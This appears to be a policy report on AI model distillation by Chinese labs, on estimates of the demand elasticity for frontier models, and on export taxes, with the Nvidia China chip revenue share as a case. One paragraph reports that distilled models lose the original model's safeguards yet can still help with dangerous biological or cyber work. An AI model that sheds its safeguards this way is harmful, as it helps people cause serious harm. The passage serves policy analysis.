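American officials disagree with some outside experts about how much distillation matters. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation improves models only "to a limited extent", and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours sanctions on the labs, but acknowledged that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any of them.

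Small experiments give a rough idea of how much distillation can improve a model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%, so nearly all the benefit came from seeing the reasoning.

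The result was different on the harder MATH test, where the teachers' reasoning added at most five points. The small model rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but questions and final answers alone raised it to 11%. A model with 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers) may be too small to use harder reasoning. Zhipu's delayed flagship has about a thousand times as many parameters, so this experiment can't show how much a large lab gains.

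*D-Skill* (2026) gets a similar benefit without any training. It compares a strong model's work with a weaker one's and turns the difference into written instructions for the weaker model. This closed 75% to 95% of the gap on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household chores and chess puzzles. The instructions improved planning and checking but couldn't supply basic abilities the weaker model lacked, such as deeper calculation.

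Distillation thus transfers ways of working more easily than raw capacity. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related point in an April memo, saying that the distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models. Distillation, which politicians often call theft, yields an imitation of some of a model's behaviour, whereas stealing the weights yields the whole model.

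A model trained to imitate another may be capable enough to do harm. Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train small specialised systems, according to a Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, of more than 80 papers and patents. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but its claim about safeguards is plausible because a distiller has little reason to copy the refusals along with the abilities.

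It is hard to tell how much of the performance of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, comes from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own research. DW reports that K3 rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* reports the Trump administration's claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable. But Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as directed mainly at Opus, a different line of Claude models. If that is right, Moonshot's own research probably explains a good part of the result.

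### What governments have done about distillation

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify and publicly list the labs behind distillation campaigns, and would let the president impose sanctions. The next day, the White House promised in a memo to share information with developers and help them improve their defences. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that defences alone won't be enough, because the labs gain a great deal and face almost no penalty when a developer catches them.

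The US government has been slow to impose that penalty. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List for distillation, though Zhipu was already on it for other reasons. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American products. A week later, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a new bill that would have the government write guidance for developers.

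China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation. It calls distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Sanctions on particular labs would also miss some of the spread of extracted abilities. Luong notes that most Chinese labs publish their weights, and Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese labs adopt extracted abilities from these releases. Abilities that a customer extracted by buying answers from an American provider can then end up in a file that anyone may download, and cutting off that customer does not remove the file from circulation.

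## Estimating the demand for frontier models

To judge a tax or cap on a model's export, a government needs to know the elasticity of foreign demand for it. The available estimates date from 2025 and 2026, and none measures exactly that elasticity.

### Which elasticity to look for

The relevant elasticity measures how much the foreign buyers under a control respond to the price of the restricted product over the whole time the control is in force. Buyers need time to test another model and rebuild their software around it, so they respond more to a control that lasts two years than to one that lasts two weeks.

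How broadly the product is defined can make an even bigger difference. Suppose five American developers each sell 100 units of hosted access. If one of them raises its price by 10%, it loses 15 units, of which 10 go to the other four developers and 5 leave the American market. The elasticity of demand for that one model is 1.5. If all five raise their prices by 10%, the switching among them cancels out and each loses only 5 units, so the elasticity for American models as a group is 0.5. This lower figure is the relevant one for a control on the whole industry, while 1.5 applies to a control on a single developer.

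A buyer of model weights pays once for the copy rather than for each use, so buyers' response to per-token prices is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for the weights.

Some of the most important buyers are also missing from the data. The Chinese labs that American officials most want to restrict either do not appear in sales records or appear under false names.

### Three estimates from one marketplace

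The three main estimates all use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token. Its customers are mostly app developers, many of them at start-ups, and programming made up nearly half of recent use in 2025. The data leave out chatbot subscribers and most large firms, which tend to buy elsewhere. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that over half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, and that Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31%. But nobody has estimated a separate elasticity for foreign customers.

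The most careful estimate comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could compare price and use while holding the model itself constant. They had 32,539 daily observations and ran the comparison in three ways:

- Comparing all models and hosts on the same day gives an elasticity of 0.55. This is too low, because better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price.
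- Comparing only hosts of the same model gives 1.08.
- Allowing also for lasting differences between hosts, and for daily swings in each model's popularity, gives 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5.

Part of that response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than its customers. Customers can let the software choose a host for them, and it takes price into account. Demirer and colleagues warn that they can't separate the software's choices from the customers' own.

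An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies that sell access to the same model, since in a textbook market nearly everyone would move to the cheapest host. Some customers stay because hosts differ in speed and reliability, and developers probably don't check prices every day. The estimate measures responses within days of a price change, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a control that lasts for years.

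The estimate is also for only one host of one model. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, because a customer who changes host is still buying tokens. Demirer and colleagues conclude that short-run demand for AI models in general is probably inelastic, though it may be much more elastic over several years. They called their figures preliminary, and the abstract of the journal version (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) doesn't include an elasticity.

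Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, plotted each model's use against its price. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This is a correlation across very different models, so it shouldn't be read as users' response to price. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs about $2 per million tokens and gets roughly 9,000 times as much use as Qwen 2 7B, which costs 5 cents, but the higher price isn't the reason for the greater use.

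*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, covers 53 models over 27 weeks up to February 2026. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, so Lisk groups each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices do move. But these averages also fall when customers switch to a cheaper model in the same group, even if no price has changed. Lisk tries to correct for this by using only the price movements predicted by the number and quality of competing products.

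The thesis estimates an average elasticity of 0.78, based on a guess that the total market is twice the size of what OpenRouter carries. The elasticity is 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times that size and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the method gives the implausible result that customers buy more when prices rise. The 0.78 estimate deserves little confidence because assuming either a somewhat smaller or a somewhat larger market raises it.

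Lisk has stronger evidence on which models customers switch to. A cross-elasticity is the percentage rise in the use of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. It averages 0.126 between two open-weight products or two proprietary ones, but only 0.008, about fifteen times less, between an open-weight product and a proprietary one. So when a proprietary model becomes 10% more expensive, use of a typical proprietary rival rises by 1.3%, and use of a typical open-weight model by less than 0.1%.

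The thesis doesn't give an elasticity for proprietary models as a group, but its results imply one of about 0.13. In this type of demand model, the elasticity equals the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the share of the market that proprietary models don't hold, about 0.61. The result hardly changes if the market is 1.5 times OpenRouter's size. The biggest proprietary sellers in the sample are Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, so this is the closest figure to an elasticity for the American industry as a whole. It suggests that if all proprietary sellers raised prices by 10%, they would lose little more than 1% of their use within a few weeks.

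### Why an elasticity below one is odd

A company that sets its own prices shouldn't face a demand elasticity of 0.78, since a 10% price rise would increase its revenue by about 2% and reduce its computing costs.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models how far a seller should raise its price. The seller has no competitors, faces a linear demand curve and pays for computing power on every token. Its most profitable price is halfway between its cost per unit and the price at which the last customer leaves. If those are $2 and $10, it charges $6, where the elasticity of demand is 1.5. No seller in the model would choose a price where the elasticity is below 1.

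Lisk suggests that developers charge less than they could, to win users and collect data while the market is young. Customers who build their software around a model find it expensive to leave, and the developer can profit from that later. There is some evidence that customers stay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among later adopters.

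A developer may also set prices with next year's customers in mind, while the estimate measures only how customers respond within weeks. The estimate could also easily be too low, since a different assumption about market size gives 1.10.

Subscriptions can't explain Lisk's result, because OpenRouter's customers pay by the token. But a price elasticity from OpenRouter may not apply to subscribers. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains that sellers often combine a flat fee with a charge for use, and that Anthropic's plans run from $20 to $200 a month. Someone on such a plan pays nothing extra for another question until they reach the limit.

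The group figure of 0.13 is consistent with all of this. Competing developers can't raise prices together, so demand for their models as a group can be very inelastic even when each developer would lose many customers by raising its price alone.

### What a year of falling prices adds

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, between which the average price per token fell by 83%. If the lower price had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be a little over 2.

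Lower prices clearly didn't cause all of the growth in token use. Models improved during the year, and developers increasingly used them as agents, which work through long tasks and consume far more tokens. EconoTimes also reports a quarterly elasticity measure that fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Customers' real sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in six months.

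The average price is misleading too. Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that the whole fall in its average price in July came from customers choosing cheaper models. If they had kept June's mix, they would have paid almost the same per token. When a customer moves routine work to a cheap model and then runs more of it, the average price falls and use rises even though no seller has cut a price.

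The figure of 2 is still useful as a rough sign that demand responds more over a year than over a few days.

### Open-weight substitutes

Open-weight models look like excellent substitutes for proprietary ones on price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less per token than proprietary models with the same benchmark scores.

The discount on open-weight models is smaller at the top of the market. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the cheapest open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2, but the median open-weight frontier model cost only 15% less. Some open-weight models also need more tokens to do the same work. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about OpenRouter traffic, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. At that rate, GLM-5.2 has to be 62% cheaper per token to cost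 the same per task.

For most of 2025, the low prices of open-weight models attracted surprisingly few customers. These models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, by which time xAI's cheap proprietary coding model had become popular. In 2026, open-weight models' share of Vercel's traffic grew much faster.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
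|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). Open-weight models now process most of the tokens, but proprietary models still account for 86% of spending. Open-weight use is also concentrated among relatively few customers, with only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers running an open-weight model in production in June.

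Usage on OpenRouter has shifted similarly. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in one week of November. Such figures can change sharply. In early December, the most-used model on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had lost 28% of its traffic in a week. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who tracks these models closely, calls all measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise".

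### The capability gap

Proprietary models keep most of the spending because they are still better at the hardest work. Tunguz (2026) estimated in August that the six models carrying most of OpenRouter's traffic delivered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. This estimate covers the cheap models people use most, so it overstates the gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models. The best open-weight models are probably months behind, which is consistent with the five-month lag on cyber exploits that the House Homeland Security Committee reported. Open-weight models have never held a clear lead on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

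How much the gap matters depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used much more capable models than translators did. At the end of 2025, 90% of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on a benchmark index whose best model scored over 0.7. A foreign translation company could hardly notice losing access to frontier models, but a company that uses coding agents would notice at once. On Vercel's service, over 80% of spending by customers using coding agents went to Anthropic in July.

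Quality seems to attract customers to open-weight models more than low prices do. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it charged over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. Yet K3 and GLM-5.2 accounted for almost the whole rise in open-weight spending that month. This may explain why Lisk found almost no switching between closed and open-weight models only months before open-weight models accounted for more than half of Vercel's tokens. Lisk measured the response to price changes, while much of the later growth followed the release of new models.

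A new model doesn't always draw customers away from rivals. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, most of its users came from the previous Sonnet, and use of GPT-4o and Gemini barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes this as the usual pattern. In mid-2025, about half the firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. By July 2026, customers were switching between models more. Among Vercel's larger customers, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in a month.

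### The June 2026 suspension as a natural experiment

The US order that cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026 does not directly show how foreign buyers respond to losing a frontier model, because American customers lost access too, leaving no comparison group. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, the export order took effect on 12 June, and access resumed on 1 July. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order concerned foreign nationals, but that Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone.

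*Quantitative Analysis* tracks what happened on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of Zhipu's GLM models rose from a reported zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks:

- Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, so about half of the fall only reversed a temporary gain.
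- Its weekly traffic at the end of June, 5.6 trillion tokens, was higher than the 4.6 trillion or so before Fable existed.
- Zhipu released GLM-5.2 four days after the order took effect, and a good new model would have won customers anyway.
- GLM's starting share can't have been zero, because the post's own daily figures for the older GLM-5.1 put it at nearly 2%.

When Fable returned, its daily traffic on Vercel went back almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new. Some of the original users may have settled on another model. Others had probably only been trying Fable out, since it had been available for less than a week.

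At most, the suspension shows that some developers can change models within days when they have a good alternative. We can't estimate a price elasticity from it, because the price never changed. It is also a poor test of how customers would respond to losing access to frontier models, since they could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had received far more requests than Fable even before the order.

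### Weights, and a range to use

No published study estimates the elasticity of demand for model weights. Leading developers don't sell copies of their best proprietary models on an open market, and open-weight developers give copies away, so researchers have no changing price to study. The estimate from hosts of open-weight models measures demand for hosting, because the weights themselves are free.

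Demand for weights could be quite inelastic, since they may be a small part of the total cost of using a model. Suppose a foreign firm pays $20 million for a model's weights and $80 million for the computing power to run it. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand for the two together is 1.5. If the price of the weights rises by 10%, the total cost rises by only 2%, and purchases fall by 3%. The elasticity of demand for the weights alone is therefore 0.3.

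A developer facing very inelastic demand would raise its price, but the weights would then become a larger part of the buyer's costs. An open-weight rival also limits how much the developer can charge, because the buyer could avoid the entire licence fee by downloading that model and running it on the same computers.

Given how little is known, it makes sense to test any restriction against elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2.

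The lowest figure suits a short control that covers all American developers and affects buyers who need frontier ability. It is well above the 0.13 that Lisk's results imply, because even a short control would probably last longer than the few weeks those results describe. An elasticity of 1 is close to the estimates for individual products, and a seller with no cost per copy would set its price at the point where elasticity equals 1. The highest figure suits a control that lasts for years or covers only one developer, and it becomes more realistic as open-weight models catch up with the frontier.

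## Export taxes on weights and on model access

A percentage tax on exports of model weights would raise money but probably wouldn't prevent any sales. By contrast, export taxes do restrict trade in rice, and economists have a formula for how high a large exporter should set one.

### The best tax for a large exporter

When a country that supplies much of the world market sells one more tonne of a crop abroad, it earns the price of that tonne but pushes down the price of all its other exports. If the foreign price is p and foreign demand has elasticity e, the extra tonne adds only p(1 − 1/e) to export revenue. No single farmer sells enough to affect the price, so farmers together export more than is best for the country. A tax of 1/e of the foreign price corrects this. Bouët and Laborde Debucquet compare this argument to the one for an optimal import tariff, which they trace to Bickerdike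 in 1906 and Johnson in 1953.

In the earlier example of a large rice exporter, a $1 tax left the country $15.80 better off. The best tax is $2.38, which raises the gain to $23.80. At that tax, the foreign price is $10.95 and the elasticity of foreign demand is 4.6, so the tax is 1/4.6 of the price, or 22%. Before the tax, the elasticity was 3, and a government that put that figure into the formula would set the rate too high, at 33%.

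A developer that is the only seller of its model already limits its sales, which is what the tax is meant to achieve, because selling more means charging every customer less. Suppose the earlier seller, with a cost of $2, sells hosted access abroad. It has no buyers at $10, and each $1 off the price brings in ten more customers, so demand is Q = 100 − 10p. At its best price of $6, it makes 40 sales and a profit of $160. Its markup is $4 out of $6, which equals 1 divided by the elasticity of 1.5 at that price.

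If the government then follows the formula and takes two-thirds of revenue, the price rises to $8 and sales halve to 20. The developer and the treasury together earn $120, $40 less than the developer earned without the tax.

Real developers fall between the farmer and the sole seller. Bouët and Laborde Debucquet cite work by Rodrik in which the best tax depends on both the elasticity of foreign demand, e, and the size of the exporting firms. In a simple model where firms choose how much to sell, a firm with a share s of the country's exports should pay a tax of (1 − s)/e. Five equal firms should each pay four-fifths of the textbook rate, and a sole seller should pay nothing.

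There may be a case for taxing American models as a group. Lisk's results imply an elasticity of about 0.13 for all proprietary models, which suggests that competition keeps prices well below the level that would earn the industry the most. A tax that raised every developer's price could therefore bring in more money from abroad. But this works only if the tax changes the price, and a tax that takes a share of the revenue from weights doesn't.

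### Why a share of revenue restricts nothing

A seller with no cost per copy sets the price p that maximizes its revenue, pQ(p). If the government takes a share t of that revenue, the seller keeps (1 − t)pQ(p). The same price maximizes both amounts, because a seller that keeps 75 cents of every dollar still earns the most when revenue is highest.

With the same demand as before, the developer earns the most by charging $5 for each copy of the weights, and sells 50 copies for total revenue of $250. A 25% tax changes neither the price nor the number of copies sold. The treasury collects $62.50 and the developer keeps $187.50.

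Hosted access is different because the tax applies to revenue, with no deduction for computing costs. The seller behaves as if its cost per customer had risen from c to c/(1 − t), here from $2 to $2.67. The price rises from $6 to $6.33 and sales fall from 40 to 36.7. Foreign customers bear $12.78 of the $13.89 total loss. The exporting country loses only $1.11 because the treasury gains almost as much as the developer loses.

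A fixed charge on each sale does restrict exports of weights, because it adds a cost to every copy. The table compares both kinds of tax, with each fixed charge set at 25% of the original price.

| What the developer sells | Tax | Price | Sales | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no cost per copy | 25% of revenue | $5 → $5 | 50 → 50 | 0% |
| Weights, no cost per copy | $1.25 a copy | $5 → $5.63 | 50 → 43.8 | 12.5% |
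| Hosted access, $2 cost | 25% of revenue | $6 → $6.33 | 40 → 36.7 | 8% |
| Hosted access, $2 cost | $1.50 a customer | $6 → $6.75 | 40 → 32.5 | 19% |

These results depend on the straight demand line. If demand instead has an elasticity of 2 at every price, a seller with a $2 cost charges $4. A 25% tax on revenue then raises the price to $5.33 and cuts the quantity sold by 44%.

The higher elasticity accounts for only part of the difference. A seller facing a straight-line demand curve, with an elasticity of 2 at its chosen price, would lose 17% of its sales to the same tax. On such a curve, buyers respond more strongly to each further price increase, which discourages the seller from passing on the tax. With constant elasticity they don't, so the seller raises its price by the full third. A government that knew the current elasticity exactly could therefore still misjudge the tax's effect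 on sales by a factor of more than two.

Sellers also raise their prices by the full third when competition has already pushed those prices down to cost. Competition may have roughly this effect among companies that host the same open-weight model. At the test elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2, sales would fall by 13%, 25% and 44%.

### Where the zero-cost result breaks down

Competition between developers that sell weights doesn't change the result. Each developer keeps the same share of its revenue whatever price it charges, so none has a reason to change its price.

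The tax can still stop a developer from training a model. In the earlier training example, 60 home customers and 50 foreign ones each paid $10 for a copy, which brought in $1,100. A 25% tax on the foreign sales leaves the developer with $975. If training costs $1,000, the developer will not train the model, and the treasury will collect nothing.

A revenue tax could increase exports. Lisk suggests that developers may charge less than they could because they want users' data or future loyalty. The tax reduces the cash from each sale but not these other benefits, so developers have more reason to cut prices to attract users. If each foreign copy brings $1 of such benefits, the tax lowers the developer's best price from $4.50 to $4.33.

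Foreign sales of hosted access are much more sensitive to a tax when computing power is scarce. If a provider's data centres are full, serving a foreign customer means turning away a home customer. A provider that can sell a subscription for $10 at home would want to charge a foreign customer $13.33, which leaves $10 after a 25% tax. Foreign sales could fall a lot, although the provider's total sales would not.

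### What to charge for

Because a revenue share does so little to restrict access, a government that wanted a tax to do so would have to charge per copy or per token, and both have awkward effects.

One copy of the weights can serve a single laboratory or a million people. A tax of $1 million per copy might deter a university, but it would add only 1% to the $100 million that the firm in the earlier example spent on weights and computing power. Once it has paid, the firm can also use the model without limit.

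A charge per token follows use more closely, but it raises the prices of the cheapest models by the largest proportion. A charge of $1 per million tokens would make a small model that costs 5 cents per million 21 times as expensive, while the price of a $2 model would rise by half. The small model is usually less dangerous. The government could charge more for more capable models, but it would then have to rank models by danger, which is most of the work of running a licensing system.

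Neither a percentage tax nor a charge per download does much to restrict exports of open-weight models. The weights are free, so a 25% tax on their price comes to zero, and someone would have to collect a charge per download on every site that hosts the file.

### Who keeps buying

Any tax that raises the price drives away the buyers who value the model least. Suppose 80 foreign companies would each pay up to $7 for a subscription and one weapons programme would pay $1,000. If a tax raises the price from $6 to $8, only the weapons programme keeps subscribing. The tax cuts exports by 99% without reducing the danger.

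States are likely to be among the buyers who keep buying despite a tax. A military laboratory doesn't have to make a profit on what it buys, and the price of a model is small compared with the rest of a weapons budget. The labs that distil American models would probably keep buying too. If an average exchange in Alibaba's campaign used 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, all 151 million exchanges would have cost about $3 million. A 25% tax passed on in full would have added about $750,000, which is little for a company trying to match a frontier model.

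Some misuse is more sensitive to price. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message may stop if each message costs slightly more to write. A tax suits harms that grow with use and come from people with thin profit margins. It works poorly against a few determined buyers who can each do great damage.

### The Nvidia revenue share

The nearest real test of such a tax is the US government's share of Nvidia's chip sales to China. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. It allowed sales again that August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there, in exchange for a 25% share.

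The 25% rate on Nvidia's chip sales to China came out of bargaining. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that Trump first demanded 50% and that Huang suggested 15% before accepting 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nobody seems to have based the rate on an estimate of demand or harm.

The 25% charge is legally a tariff on imports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan, and a Commerce Department rule requires them to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The government collects the tariff when they arrive in the United States. The proclamation that created the tariff, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor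 Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for almost every American use and rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

The tax came with a limit on volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also certify that American orders won't be delayed, and officials still decide each application individually. Before January 2026, their default was to deny applications. The tax therefore accompanied a loosening of controls that had been close to a ban.

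Sales have been far below what the government allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) discloses requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, across Nvidia and AMD. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba among the approvals. But the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

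In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to people who spoke to Chinese media (iFeng, 2026, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*). Nvidia's finance chief said H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the quarter's data-centre revenue (iFeng, 2026).

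No public total for the money collected seems to exist, but the sales figures give an upper limit. Data-centre revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so H200 sales to China were below $890 million and a 25% share of them was below about $223 million. Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion. The earlier 15% deal may have raised nothing. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia had never paid the government a share of these sales before the 25% charge.

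The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received are about 3% of the H200s that Washington had approved, and a 25% tax can't explain so large a shortfall. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If the H200 earns a similar margin and Nvidia had chosen its price to maximise profit, the tax would cut sales by about 6% with linear demand, or by 32% with constant elasticity.

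Beijing's import controls are a better explanation. Chinese officials first blocked the H200, then let it in through import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Because both governments control the quantity, the episode provides almost no evidence of how buyers respond to the tax.

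Forecasts differ on whether Nvidia or its Chinese buyers would have paid the 15% share, but either way the tax would have stopped few sales. Bernstein analysts estimated that the share would cut the margin on the chips by 5 to 15 percentage points (International Business Times, *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*). A 15-point cut would mean that Nvidia bore the whole charge. Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass on all or any of the charge. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, expects Chinese buyers to accept an extra 15% or 25% without complaint.

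In December 2026 the H200 was still the best chip Nvidia could sell to China, but the company's forecast for the current quarter included no data-centre computing revenue from China. It had written off $400 million of unsold H200s. The US government has tightened its controls on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same 25% on its newer Blackwell chips if the government ever allowed their sale to China.

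### The barriers in American law

Under the US Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and Congress can't authorise an exception. The Supreme Court has applied the clause broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo as well as on the goods themselves. A general tax that treats exports like everything else is allowed, so the government may tax Nvidia's income wherever it arises.

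The government may also charge exporters a user fee for a service it provides, but the fee has to match the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax, although Congress had called it a user fee (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*). A charge based on the value of the goods, such as the chip tariff, is especially hard to defend as a fee.

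A second barrier is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Former officials raised this as soon as the 15% deal became public. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), one of them called the authority for the deal "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees.

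The import tariff is an attempt to get around both barriers. Its defenders can point out that the government collects it when the chips enter the country, and that it would not apply to a chip made in America. Dong argues that it is still a tax on exports, since the chips enter the country only because the government requires it. Routing them through the United States may even have weakened the government's position. The government could argue that the H20 was never an export from an American state because it went straight from Taiwan to China, but the H200 ships from the United States.

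The Congressional Research Service treats the constitutional question as open. It also doubts whether the tariff law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product for national security, covers a charge meant to earn money from exports. The constitutional question may stay open because the companies that pay could lose their licences if they sued and won, which gives them little reason to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not an end to the arrangement. Dong thinks competitors, cloud providers and some states could also sue.

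The government couldn't use the same workaround for model weights, because an American developer trains its model in an American data centre and there is no import to tax. A percentage charge on licensed transfers would conflict with the ban on licence fees. Congress could lift that ban, but the constitutional problem would remain.

Hosted access might fall outside the Export Clause, which protects "articles" and the services closely tied to exporting them. A foreign customer who sends questions to a computer in Virginia may not be receiving an article. If courts agreed, Congress could tax foreign use of American models, though a charge attached to a licence would still need a change to the 2018 act. Of the two ways to export a model, hosted access is probably the easier to tax and the one where a revenue tax has some effect on sales.

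### The moratorium on electronic transmissions

Other governments have no Export Clause, but until March 2026 those in the WTO had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise covered software, according to PwC's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), though members disputed its scope. Governments argued mostly about import duties, but the original wording didn't specify imports or exports, so a duty on exported weights could have broken the promise too.

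The moratorium expired on 30 March 2026, at the end of a ministerial conference in Cameroon. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension.

A narrower commitment may replace it. A group of 66 members has been pursuing a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which bans these duties among its signatories (Digital Watch, *WTO Ministerial*). A signatory that wanted to tax exports of weights would have to check whether the ban covers exports.

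Even with the lapse, Jose thinks immediate duties are unlikely because they are hard to administer. Customs officers can inspect and weigh a shipment of soybeans, but a file may cross the border encrypted, at no declared price, between two offices of the same company. The lapse matters least for the United States, whose developers have the strongest models to export, because its constitution still forbids export taxes.

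### Signs that a tax is failing

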